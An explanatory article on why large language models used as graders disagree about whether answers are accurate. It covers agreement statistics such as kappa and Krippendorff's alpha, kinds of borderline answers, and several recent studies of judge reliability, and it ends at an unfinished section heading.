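# Why LLM judges disagree about whether an answer is accurate, and what their disagreement reveals

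## How a language model grades an answer, and how agreement between graders is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that grades the output of another system, usually another language model. It reads a question and an answer and returns a verdict, here usually "accurate" or "inaccurate". *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) defines the judge a little more broadly, as a language model that applies criteria or a rubric to another model's output, and gives the usual reason for using one, that it is cheaper and faster than a human grader.

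The method dates from 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues named it and gave it an early systematic test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. GPT-4's preferences between chatbot answers matched those of human experts more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts matched one another. Judges' verdicts are now used to compute benchmark scores, which researchers commonly report as the share of answers the judge marks correct, according to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). The verdicts are also used in continuous monitoring, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes, and in preference-based training, which *FairJudge* (2026) mentions.

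Judges mostly agree on clear answers and disagree mainly on borderline ones, which a reasonable grader could call either accurate or inaccurate under the rules as written. To see why, it helps to know what information a judge is given and how to interpret a figure like "85% agreement".

### One grading call

A grading call consists of one prompt and one reply, which contains the verdict. The prompt contains the question, the response to grade, a rubric (written rules that define each label), and often a reference answer, which the judge should treat as correct.

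Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) ran about the simplest version in *Judging the Judges*. They gave nine models 400 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions with short reference answers, and told the judges to grade each response with a single word, "correct" or "incorrect". Their example question asks for the five monarchs of the House of Tudor, leaving out Lady Jane Grey. The reference answer is Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward VI, Mary I and Elizabeth I. A judge can tell that a response listing James I is wrong just by comparing it with the reference. A response that ends "Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", with no numerals, is harder to grade. It contains nothing false, so whether it passes depends on how complete an answer the rubric requires and, if the rubric leaves that open, on the judge.

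A judge sometimes gives several marks in one call. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave language models a graduate economics exam. The judge, unlike the models tested, saw the verified answer and a worked solution. It marked whether the final answer was correct, whether the response contained an explanation, whether the reasoning followed a path equivalent to the worked solution, and whether that reasoning supported the final answer. Only the first of these marks is a verdict on accuracy in the sense used here.

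A judge can also be shown two responses to the same question and asked to pick the better one or declare a tie. Most of the early evidence about judges came from these pairwise comparisons, but their verdicts don't show whether both responses are wrong.

### Against a reference, or against the world

The judge's task, and the kinds of errors it makes, depend on whether the prompt includes a reference answer. If it does, the judge checks whether the response amounts to the same answer. Otherwise, the judge has to work out whether the response is true, using either what it learned in training or documents retrieved for it.

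When there is no reference, the response itself can mislead the judge. Zheng and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to elementary maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. They tested it on ten maths questions, showing it two models' responses to each in both orders, for a total of 20 trials. With the default prompt, GPT-4 called an incorrect answer correct in 14 trials. When told to solve the problem first, it still did so in 6, and in many cases its own working repeated exactly the mistake in the response. The count fell to 3 when the researchers had GPT-4 answer each question in a separate call and pasted that answer into the grading prompt as the reference. Since the reference came from GPT-4 itself, the gain seems to come from working out the answer before seeing the responses. Twenty trials with a 2023 model give no usable error rate for current judges,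 but later work has used the same idea. One of the prompts in *JudgeBench* (2024), a test collection for judges, also tells the judge to write its own reference answer before it analyses the responses.

A judge with a reference has the opposite weakness, because it can reject accurate answers that the reference leaves out. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) graded 624 answers to open-ended factual questions with a judge that saw only the reference list. The judge wrongly accepted 5 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the list was incomplete. The same study identified 26 answers that the reference-based labels marked incorrect but that human annotators judged factually correct. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges with only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them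 0.65 to 0.78.

Retrieved facts have a price, though. Feng and colleagues built a grader that trusts a match with the reference and otherwise turns to a short factual note. A program retrieves the evidence for that note from the question alone, so that the response cannot shape it. They compared this grader with a plain correct-or-incorrect judge that ran on the same model but saw only the references. On fresh answers, the average shortfall from full marks on correct answers fell from 0.198 to 0.082. The average credit for incorrect answers rose from 0.027 to 0.073. (The new grader also fills in a structured form and has a finer scale, so the facts may not account for the whole change.)

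"Accurate" can mean "matches the reference" or "is true". Feng and colleagues estimate that, in their sample, about 30% of the answers labeled "incorrect" based on the reference were factually correct, and about 4% of those labeled "correct" were factually wrong. A judge working from the reference and a judge checking the facts could disagree on all of these answers even if both did their own tasks correctly.

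### Four possible outcomes

Comparing a judge's verdicts with trusted verdicts, usually from humans, sorts every answer into one of four cells. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests language models on legal questions about statutes, reports the figures for its own judge as percentages of all the answers checked.

| | Humans: accurate | Humans: inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: accurate** | correct acceptance, 61.2% | false acceptance, 0.9% |
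| **Judge: inaccurate** | false rejection, 10.8% | correct rejection, 27.1% |

A false acceptance is an inaccurate answer that the judge calls accurate, and a false rejection is an accurate answer that it calls inaccurate. The columns give two rates. Sensitivity is the share of accurate answers that the judge accepts, here 61.2 / (61.2 + 10.8), or 0.85. Specificity is the share of inaccurate answers that it rejects, here 27.1 / (27.1 + 0.9), or 0.97. Either rate alone is close to useless. Lee and colleagues use the extreme case of a judge that accepts everything, which has a sensitivity of 1 but a specificity of 0.

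The judge and the humans agree on 88.3% of these answers, but that figure doesn't show that the judge wrongly rejects twelve answers for every one it wrongly accepts. According to *Beyond Case Law*, the judge may reject an answer that is consistent with the facts but underspecified, where a human would accept it. This depends on the judge's threshold, which is how much error or omission an answer can contain before the judge marks it inaccurate.

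### Agreement beyond chance

Often nobody has trusted verdicts, and the most one can do is compare two judges with each other. The obvious measure is raw agreement, the share of answers on which their verdicts match. But two judges that accept nearly everything will match nearly all the time, even if neither reads the answers. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

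κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if each judge assigned labels at its usual rate but regardless of the answer. The denominator is the most by which agreement could exceed chance, and kappa is the share of that maximum the judges reach. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two judges each accept 90% of answers and agree on 85%. For two labels, *Beyond kappa*, a paper on agreement in medical diagnosis, calculates p_e, the agreement expected by chance, by multiplying the judges' rates for each label and adding the products. By chance, both judges would accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the answers and both would reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so p_e is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17.

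The counts explain the large drop from 85%. Out of 1,000 answers, both judges accept 825, both reject 25, and they split on the remaining 150. Each judge rejects 100 answers in total. The other judge rejects only 25 of those, compared with the 10 expected by chance, so the two judges mostly identify different answers as bad.

Now hold raw agreement at 85% and change only how often the judges accept:

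| Each judge accepts | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 82% | 0.17 |
| 80% | 85% | 68% | 0.53 |
| 70% | 85% | 58% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 85% | 50% | 0.70 |

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. When one label dominates, the agreement expected by chance is so high that actual agreement can exceed it only slightly, and a few disagreements remove most of that margin. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners rated 60 eyes yes or no and agreed on 53 of them, or 88%. They agreed on yes for 52 eyes and on no for one, and kappa was 0.18. Changing the 53 agreements to 27 yeses and 26 noes, while leaving the disagreements unchanged, raises kappa to 0.77.

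*High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out that the paradox also appears when the skew comes from a grader who favours one label, rather than from the answers. With LLM judges, the verdicts may be skewed because a strong model got most questions right, or because the judge tolerates so much error that it would pass most answers in almost any set. Kappa alone does not show whether the skew comes from the answers or the judge.

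*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside chance-corrected figures because safety labels are often heavily skewed. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), whose human-labelled validation sets are skewed by design, replaces kappa with two other measures and reports them alongside raw agreement. The first is PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa), which with two labels amounts to fixing chance agreement at one half. The second is Gwet's AC1, whose estimate of chance agreement falls as one label becomes dominant. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of legal document retrieval, argues for the closely related AC2 for similar reasons.

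Replacing kappa with one of these substitutes can change the result considerably. For the two judges above that each accept 90%, the same thousand pairs of verdicts give a kappa of 0.17, a PABAK of 0.70 and an AC1 of about 0.82. With two labels, PABAK is raw agreement on a different scale, so it can't show that the judges reject mostly different answers. Kappa can, but when there are few rejections it depends on very little data. In the eye study, it depended on the eight eyes that at least one examiner turned down. It is safest to publish the counts in the four cells, because readers can compute any of these coefficients from them.

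The argument mostly goes away when the labels are balanced. *Wrong and More Confident* had two judges grade 2,634 exam responses against verified answers. One judge marked 1,491 of them correct, a little over half, and the two agreed on 97.6%, with a kappa of 0.95. Even here the disagreements lean one way, because the second judge rejected only 6 of those 1,491. Nearly all of the sixty or so disagreements must therefore be responses that only the second judge accepted. Humans sometimes agree less often, as when two annotators who looked up the facts for Feng and colleagues disagreed on 44 of 400 answers, which is 89% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.74.

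Other coefficients work in a similar way. Thakur and colleagues used Cohen's kappa in an early version of their study, then switched to Scott's pi because of theoretical objections to kappa. Scott's pi estimates chance agreement from the two graders' pooled label rates. Percent agreement could still be much higher than the coefficient. One of their judges, Llama-3 8B, agreed with humans well over 80% of the time but had a Scott's pi of only 59 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

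Krippendorff's alpha is the coefficient to use when there are more than two graders. It is 1 minus the graders' actual disagreement divided by the disagreement expected if all the labels were shuffled at random among the answers. A value of 1 again means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level of chance. On an ordered scale, alpha can also take the size of a disagreement into account, so that a 4 against a 5 counts less than a 1 against a 5. With two graders and two labels, alpha is very close to kappa, and skewed labels lower it for the same reason.

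### An audit of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) is the largest recent demonstration of how far raw agreement and kappa can differ. The researchers tested 21 language models from nine providers as judges, from the small Qwen 3 8B to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and collected about 541,000 judgments over 118 runs. They used three existing test collections: MT-Bench, which has 2,391 comparisons between chatbot answers with human preferences; JudgeBench, which has 350 items labelled for objective correctness; and RewardBench, which has 2,981 pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. Each judge graded the items once for comparison with the human labels. On MT-Bench, the researchers also swapped the order of the two answers to look for position bias, a tendency to favour whichever answer is in a given place. Most of the judges also graded MT-Bench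 and JudgeBench several times to test whether their verdicts stayed the same. The researchers suppressed the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results may not carry over to judges that reason before they answer.

The audit illustrates the statistics well, but its results concern choices between two answers and compare judges with human labels, not with one another. It therefore does not measure how often judges disagree about whether a single answer is accurate.

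On MT-Bench, each judge's raw agreement with the human labels was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, 0.51, and agreed with the human labels 84.9% of the time. The average gap was about 24 points on JudgeBench and about 10 on RewardBench.

Norman and colleagues' own numbers don't support their claim that chance agreement explains the gap. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie), and they take chance agreement there to be about one third. With 85% raw agreement, that would give a kappa of about 0.78, far above the 0.48 they report. Skewed labels can't explain the difference either, because they describe the labels as balanced.

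Ties are the likelier explanation. The audit's raw figure leaves out comparisons that humans called a tie, while its kappa seems to include them. The original MT-Bench study found that GPT-4 agreed with humans on 85% of comparisons without ties, but only 66% with ties counted. With 66% agreement and a chance level of one third, kappa is 0.49, almost exactly the audit's figure. That study used a different judge, so the match is only suggestive. RewardBench has no ties because one response is always the chosen one, and there the audit's two figures are consistent. Claude Opus 4.6's raw agreement of 94.3% implies a kappa of about 0.89, and the audit reports 0.88. Much of the 33-to-41-point gap therefore probably comes from computing the two figures on different sets of items, so any comparison of a raw percentage with a kappa should first check that both cover the same items.

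The evidence from repeated runs is stronger, because it does not depend on how anyone counts ties in the human labels. It shows that a judge can agree with itself almost perfectly and still be influenced by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time it graded MT-Bench, with an alpha of 0.992 across runs, the highest of any judge in that part of the audit. It also had the worst position bias of all 21 judges. Over pairs that it saw in both orders, its share of verdicts for the first-placed answer was 19 points away from an even split.

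Judges that did well on one benchmark did not always do well on another. When the 21 judges were ranked by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, where the labels are based on human preference, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where they are based on objective correctness.

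## Which answers judges disagree about

A rubric often leaves the judge to decide points such as how precise a date must be, or whether a correct answer still counts as accurate if it includes a false aside. Even a simple factual question raises several such points, and two judges can decide them differently without either one misreading the answer.

Suppose the question is "On what date did a human first step on the Moon?", the reference answer is "20 July 1969", and the rubric's only instruction is to mark each answer accurate or inaccurate.

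### Four answers about the Moon landing

The answer "July 1969" is true but leaves out the day. It is inaccurate if an answer must contain everything in the reference, but accurate if an answer only has to be free of errors. The question asks for a date, which favours the stricter standard, but many people would accept a month and year as a date.

The answer "Probably 20 July 1969" gives the right date but hedges. A judge that checks only the date will accept it, while one that expects a firm answer may not. Accepting it seems more reasonable because it gives only one date. Accepting "20 or 21 July 1969" would be harder to defend.

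Judges can disagree about an answer that responds correctly to the question but adds a false detail. If the question is when people first landed on the Moon, an example is "20 July 1969, on Apollo 12." The date is right, but the mission was Apollo 11. A judge will pass this answer if it grades only the date, but fail it if it grades every statement.

"21 July 1969" looks like a plain mistake next to the reference. But Neil Armstrong stepped onto the surface at 02:56 universal time on 21 July, when it was still the evening of 20 July in the United States, and the question doesn't specify a time zone. The verdict depends on whether the judge must follow the reference or may accept another true answer. (A judge that has never connected the landing with time zones will also reject it, for a different reason.)

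These rules are independent. A judge can require an answer to give the day and still overlook a wrong mission, or do the opposite. So two judges that reject the same number of answers may reject different ones.

### Kinds of borderline answers

The Moon answers cover only some of the ways in which an answer can be borderline.

| Kind of answer | Example | Point the rubric leaves open |
|---|---|---|
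| Underspecified | "July 1969" | How much detail an answer needs |
| Partly right | Three of the five Tudor monarchs | Whether part of the answer is enough |
| Right, with a false extra detail | "20 July 1969, on Apollo 12" | Whether the verdict covers the whole response |
| Right conclusion, wrong reasoning | A correct total from two errors that cancel out | Whether the reasoning counts |
| Hedged | "Probably 20 July 1969" | How much doubt an answer may express |
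| Rounded or in another form | "1969-07-20", or 5,900 for 5,882 | Which formats and what precision are acceptable |
| Outdated | A safety rule that has since changed | The date on which the answer must be true |
| Answer to an ambiguous question | "21 July 1969" | Whether any reasonable reading of the question counts |
| Answer that conflicts with a doubtful reference | A correct answer marked against a wrong key | Whether the judge may overrule the reference |

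The categories overlap. For example, "21 July 1969" answers an ambiguous question and also conflicts with a reference that is right only in some time zones. Answers that differ from the reference only in format should be the easiest to grade, because "1969-07-20" and "20 July 1969" are the same date. Rounded answers are harder, because someone has to decide how far off a number may be.

Underspecified and partly right answers are a known weak point of grading against a reference, as Feng and colleagues note.

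Either the answer or the reference can be outdated. A 2022 reform split South Korea's national fire-safety code in two, and *Beyond Case Law* reports that models trained on older text often produce the obsolete standards. The researchers avoided this problem by using only the law in force on 30 April 2025. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) dropped 3 of 74 discrepant cases because the official answer key conflicted with current medical knowledge. A judge that followed the key in those cases would have marked up-to-date answers wrong.

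### Too little detail, or too much

The clearest evidence on detail comes from *Beyond Case Law*, which used questions that members of the public had asked about fire-safety rules on a government portal, with officials' replies as the references. GPT-4o was the judge, and in this comparison it had also written the answers. It rejected answers that humans accepted in 10.8% of cases, and accepted answers that humans rejected in 0.9%. It had to return 1 if an answer was "factually correct and sufficiently comprehensive relative to the gold answer", and 0 otherwise, which left it to decide how much detail was sufficient.

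Some of the answers that only the judge rejected were underspecified, like "July 1969". The study prints just one of the answers that only the judge rejected, and it includes too much. Someone had asked whether an open-air vehicle ramp could go without fire detectors. The official reply was that the ramp might come under an exemption for barns and other places open to the outside air, and that the local fire station could settle the details. The model's answer listed that exemption and seven others, including ones for bathrooms and press factories.

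The humans accepted this answer. The researchers think the judge probably rejected it for giving a list where the reference recommends asking the fire station, but they can only guess, because the judge returned a single digit with no explanation. The judge's verdict is also defensible, because the answer presents bathrooms and factories as parts of a vehicle ramp and leaves the reader to find the one exemption that applies. The study thus gives missing detail as the reason for rejection in one place and extra detail in another. Both explanations could be true if the judge penalised any departure from the reference, but the study doesn't count how many rejected answers were of each kind.

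The study's example of an answer that only the judge accepted is about when the first fire inspection is due for military buildings with no recorded approval date. The official advice was to ask the Ministry of National Defense for the date, while the model's answer was to check the regulations or ask the fire authorities. The study's summary says the humans were right to penalise the answer as imprecise because it didn't mention the ministry. But the note beside the example defends the answer and criticises the judge for rejecting it, although the judge had accepted it. The example still shows that a verdict can depend on how specific the advice must be, but the study's account does not settle who was right.

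*LongRecall* (2025) also found that LLM judges were stricter than people when it compared the majority verdict of several judges with that of human graders. On questions with many possible answers, some of the disagreements were about whether secondary details were necessary. Most of the disagreements the study examined were matches that people accepted and the judges rejected. People were not always right to accept them, though. In one economics question, the reference was about investment inflows and job creation, while the answer discussed lost market access and economic uncertainty. The human graders accepted the answer as a broader view of the same subject, but the judges rejected it. A careful human might have rejected it too, since it apparently made neither of the reference's points.

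People also disagree with one another about missing detail. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* turned closed-ended exam questions into open-ended ones and sorted the discrepancies by type. Twelve answers addressed the right issue in less detail than the official answer, and human assessors approved 8 and rejected 4. Another 20 answered a valid alternative reading of the question, and the assessors approved 19. The samples are small, but people seem to readily accept a different reading of an ambiguous question and to be much less sure how much detail to require.

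### Wrong reasoning and wrong references

When an answer includes its working, the judge also has to decide whether a bad derivation matters. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) looked at physics answers where five AI markers agreed with one another but not with the human marker. In one, a student-style response generated by a language model calculated the extra force on the entire base of a jug instead of on its cork, and got about 5,882 newtons when the correct solution was 5,760. The human marker gave it zero, but all five AI markers gave it full marks even though they had the correct solution.

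The two numbers differ by about 2%, so the markers may have mistaken the difference for rounding, or they may have given credit for a derivation that looked orderly. But it is hard to call this answer borderline, because both the method and the result were wrong. It calculated the wrong force, and no reasonable rounding rule would excuse that.

The same study also gave the markers deliberately false reference solutions. On five short numerical questions, all five markers then gave zero to answers that the human had marked fully correct. These zeros were mistakes only if the markers' task was to check the facts rather than follow the reference.

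### A bar-exam answer that scored 1, 7 and 8

A disagreement over Thai bar exam answers is more fully documented, because the graders wrote down their reasons. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and a panel of language models scored the same 15 answers, all with access to the question, the official answer and the official grading regulation. Under the regulation, the score depends on both the conclusion and the reasoning. A correct conclusion earns 0 to 1 point out of 10 if the reasoning is "unusable", 5 to 6 if it is "acceptable", and 7 to 8 if it is "good".

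In the question the examiners disagreed about, a company had replaced its directors and registered the change, but the Royal Gazette had not yet published it. Two of the former directors then bought 20 refrigerators in the company's name and kept them. The correct answer is that the seller could demand the price from the company, because under Section 1023/1 of the Civil and Commercial Code a company cannot use its directors' lack of authority as a defence against someone who dealt with it in good faith.

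One candidate reached the correct conclusion and explained that outsiders could not have known about the change before its publication, but never named Section 1023/1. Examiner A treated the omission as decisive and gave the answer a 1. Examiner B found the section "implicit but not named", thought the reasoning supported the conclusion, and gave the answer a 7. Examiner C gave it an 8. The regulation has no rule for a correct conclusion that lacks a key citation, so an examiner could defend either a low or a high score.

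Three LLM judges gave scores in between. Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 Pro gave 5.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 6. All three called the reasoning acceptable but rated it below "good" because the section number was missing. If the pass mark were 5, only examiner A would have failed the answer.

Their reasons should be read with some caution. Examiner A and all three judges described the translated answer as using Section 1023, but the answer in the study cites only Section 66, which concerns the company's purpose. They may have meant the substance of the rule rather than its number.

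Two other answers to the same question produced a similar split:

| Grader | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiner A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Examiner B | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Examiner C | 8 | 7 | 6.5 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 5.5 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5.5 | 7 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 8 | 8 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 5.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Examiner A objected that the second answer reached "the right conclusion by a wrong route". Here the graders also disagreed about what the answer contained. Examiner A thought it ignored the difference between registering the change and publishing it, while GPT-5.4 Pro gave it credit for citing that difference. An unwritten rule can't explain that part of the disagreement.

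The two smaller GPT models took opposite approaches. GPT-5.4 Mini usually noted that the reasoning was wrong or incomplete, then gave a high score because the conclusion was correct. The regulation clearly doesn't allow this, since it requires graders to consider the conclusion and the reasons together. GPT-5.4 Nano gave two of the answers very low scores because of a missing citation, much as examiner A did, but it was more generous with the first answer. Of the 26 language models that served as judges, 22 gave these three answers an average score of at least 5, and only Nano's average was below 3.

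The two groups disagreed about the conclusion itself in one answer to a different question, which asked who owed money to a chicken supplier. Examiner B gave the answer a 4 because the candidate had named the wrong party but reasoned fairly well. Claude 4.6 Opus also gave it a 4, but judged the conclusion close enough to the official one and the reasoning weak. The same score can reflect opposite verdicts on the conclusion because the score ranges in the regulation overlap.

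Most of the examiners' disagreement came from the three answers in the table. Akarajaradwong and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.36 for the examiners on all 15 answers and 0.73 without those three. For the three larger judges, alpha barely changed, from 0.77 to 0.79. This fits with graders diverging where the rubric has a gap. But the study had only three examiners, and one accounts for nearly all the disagreement, so it can't show how common that examiner's reading is among Thai examiners.

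### Writing the missing rules down

If gaps in the rubric cause disagreements, more detailed rules should prevent some of them. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models that can search for information, used a prompt with rules for several kinds of borderline answer. A correct answer had to contain all the important information in the reference and nothing that contradicted it. Hedging was allowed if the response included the full reference answer and no incorrect information.

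Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, went further and wrote separate rules for three types of question. They were testing ways to measure a model's uncertainty and wrote 539 questions of each type:

- A single-answer question has one correct answer. The judge accepts that answer or a clear synonym, ignores the reasoning, and allows extra description that doesn't contradict the main answer. It rejects a response that offers several candidates, such as "maybe X or Y", unless all of them are correct.
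- A multi-answer question, such as one asking for either of the two main factions in the English Civil War, has several correct answers. The judge accepts any part of the list but rejects the response if even one item is wrong.
- An ambiguous question lacks information that the reader would need, as in "When was that building constructed?" The judge accepts a response that asks for clarification, points out the ambiguity or declines to answer. It rejects any response that commits to a specific answer.

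The Moon answers show how much the choice of rules matters. The table applies three sets of rules literally, using the single-answer rules from Goloburda and colleagues.

| Answer | *Beyond Case Law* | *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* | Goloburda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "July 1969" | Unclear | Not correct | Incorrect |
| "Probably 20 July 1969" | Unclear | Correct | Probably correct |
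| "20 July 1969, on Apollo 12" | Probably incorrect | Unclear | Probably correct |
| "21 July 1969" | Unclear | Incorrect | Incorrect |

Even the longer prompts leave some cases unclear. The Over-Searching prompt bans incorrect information as part of its rule about hedging. Apollo 12 is incorrect, but it doesn't contradict the date in the reference, and the answer isn't hedged, so a judge could accept or reject the answer. The rules from Goloburda and colleagues allow extra description but don't specify whether it has to be true.

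Someone also has to choose the right set of rules for each question. If the Moon question counts as ambiguous because it doesn't specify a time zone, "20 July 1969" and "21 July 1969" are both wrong, and the only correct response is to ask which time zone the questioner means. Goloburda and colleagues avoided this problem by writing each question to fit one of the types. A judge that grades answers to ordinary users' questions would need a person or another model to sort the questions first.

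The researchers checked their judge, GPT-5, by having one human annotator grade 50 responses from each model for each type of question, under the same guidelines. The annotator and the judge agreed on 98.0% of responses to single-answer questions, 99.3% for multi-answer questions and 100% for ambiguous ones. Five models should give 250 responses of each type, but no whole number out of 250 rounds to 99.3%. Since 149 out of 150 does, the check may have covered only three of the models.

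These results show that a person and a judge can apply the same detailed rules to short factual answers almost identically. They don't show that the rules caused the agreement, because the researchers never had the judge grade the same responses under a general rubric. The responses were also unusually easy to grade. Annotators had edited or discarded questions until each single-answer question had only one valid answer, and the models had to reply in one short sentence with no explanation, which left little room for false extra details or faulty reasoning. Because only one person graded the responses, the results also can't show how often two people would disagree under these rules.

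The 100% figure is the least informative of the three. The judge labelled only 23 of the five models' 2,695 responses to ambiguous questions as asking for clarification, so a judge that labelled every response "answered" would have matched more than 99% of those labels.

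## What a two-way verdict leaves out

"20 July 1969", "July 1969", "1969" and "the 1960s" are all true answers to the question of when people first landed on the Moon, but each is less precise than the one before. A judge that can only return "accurate" or "inaccurate" needs a threshold for how precise an answer must be, and all answers on the same side of that threshold get the same label. If the rubric doesn't set the threshold, the judge has to choose one.

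### Accurate enough for what

In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), the philosopher J. L. Austin asked whether the sentence "France is hexagonal" is true or false. He thought it might be good enough for a general but not for a geographer. He concluded that it is a rough description, and that neither "true" nor "false" fits it.

"July 1969" works the same way. It is accurate enough for someone who wants to know whether the Moon landing came before Woodstock that August, but not for someone printing a calendar of anniversaries. When a rubric contains only an instruction to mark answers accurate or inaccurate, the judge has to assume what the answer will be used for.

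*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Wallach and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes vagueness from ambiguity. A task is ambiguous when it gives too little information to choose one interpretation. A vague task leaves the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers unclear. The Moon question is ambiguous because it doesn't give a time zone, and adding "universal time" removes the ambiguity. It is also vague about whether "July 1969" is precise enough, and it stays vague until someone decides how much detail an answer needs.

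Where a judge draws the line between accurate and inaccurate can determine which of two systems looks better. Suppose system A answers every date question with the right month and year but no day, while system B gives the correct full date half the time and a wrong year the other half. A judge that requires the day scores A at 0% and B at 50%, while a judge that accepts the month and year scores A at 100% and B still at 50%. Both judges apply their rules correctly, but someone who sees only the scores can't tell which rule produced them.

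### Five models and 997 claims

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, August 2026), a study by the fact-checking company Lenz, shows how differently current models divide up degrees of accuracy. It reports five models' verdicts on claims that users had recently submitted to Lenz's platform. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5, all with web search.

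The platform first rewrote each claim in neutral language, and all five models received the same text. The prompt gave the date on which the user had submitted the claim and asked for a few sentences of reasoning, a verdict, and a confidence score from 1 to 10. The models could not abstain and had to choose one of five verdicts: "True" (accurate), "Mostly True" (accurate apart from minor caveats or omissions), "Mixed" (both accurate and inaccurate elements), "Mostly False" (largely inaccurate but with some basis in fact), or "False" (inaccurate).

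All five models gave a usable verdict on 997 of the 1,000 claims, and they agreed on 365 of those (37%). The table shows how far apart the two most distant verdicts were on each claim.

| Largest gap between two verdicts | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 37% |
| One step, such as True and Mostly True | 400 | 40% |
| Two steps, such as True and Mixed | 123 | 12% |
| Three steps, such as True and Mostly False | 75 | 8% |
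| Four steps, True and False | 34 | 3% |

Most disagreements were between neighbouring verdicts, but on 232 claims (23%) two models were at least two steps apart. Krippendorff's alpha, which here counts small gaps as less serious than large ones, was 0.77. Krippendorff advises relying on labels only if alpha is at least 0.80 and drawing tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80. Gemini and Sonar gave the same verdict least often, 49% of the time, and Gemini and Grok most often, 76% of the time.

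One of the claims that divided the models most was "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world." Gemini called it True, Claude and Grok called it Mostly True, and GPT and Sonar called it False. Some countries have abolished slavery in law without making it a crime, so the verdict depends partly on what "illegal" means, and partly on how much a few exceptions matter in a claim about every country. Other wide splits probably had more to do with what each model found online. For example, the models also ranged from True to False on whether a downloadable dataset has a field labelled "required annual change", which anyone can check by opening the file.

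Gemini's tendency to choose True or False rather than a verdict in between accounts for some of the widest gaps. The study lists 20 claims that at least one model rated True and another rated False, and Gemini gave one of those two verdicts on all 20. On 14 of them, no other model gave the same verdict as Gemini, so the gap would have been smaller without it.

The five models agreed much less often on the middle verdicts. When at least three called a claim True, all five did 54% of the time. The rate was 51% for False, but only 5% for Mostly True, 7% for Mixed and 11% for Mostly False.

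Part of this difference comes from the scale, because a model can miss a middle verdict in two directions but can miss True only by rating the claim too low. Suppose each model independently has a 12% chance of rating a claim one step too high, where the scale allows it, and a 12% chance of rating it one step too low. Majorities for True would then be unanimous about 54% of the time, as they were in the study. For middle verdicts, the figure would be about 28%. The observed 5% to 11% is lower still, so on these assumptions the second direction of error explains only about half of the difference.

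Label frequency can't explain the rest. The models returned Mostly True more often than False, 941 times against 788, yet majorities for False were more than nine times as likely to be unanimous. Jordanov and colleagues suggest that claims with a clear answer are easier to judge, and that the models may disagree about where one label ends and the next begins. Both explanations seem likely, but the study can't separate their effects.

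The confidence scores may be more useful than the study suggests. The models gave a 9 or 10 in 76% of their answers, and they agreed less about confidence than about the verdicts, with an alpha of 0.44. Jordanov and colleagues conclude that a single model's confidence doesn't separate contested claims from settled ones, but their tables imply that Claude's does to some extent. All five models gave a 9 or 10 on 451 claims, and only 3% of those had verdicts two or more steps apart. Claude, which was the least confident on average, gave a 9 or 10 on 502 claims, including those 451. Even if the verdicts were that far apart on all of the other 51, such gaps would affect at most about 13% of the claims on which Claude was this confident, and at least a third of the rest.

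There are several reasons not to treat 63% as the rate at which LLM judges disagree about answers. Lenz is a fact-checking company, so it has a commercial interest in showing that a single chatbot is unreliable. The models judged standalone claims without a question or a reference answer, which is harder than checking a date against an answer key. The claims have no trusted labels, so the study can't show which model was right. Each model also judged each claim only once, so some of the disagreement may be random variation between runs.

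About one in seven verdicts in the Claude Fable 5 column came from another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 failed to return a valid verdict on 145 claims, so the researchers used Opus 4.8 for those, and it returned valid verdicts on all but three. The web version of *Beyond Benchmarks* lists safety refusals, timeouts and rate limits among the failures that led to this substitution.

### Moving the cut

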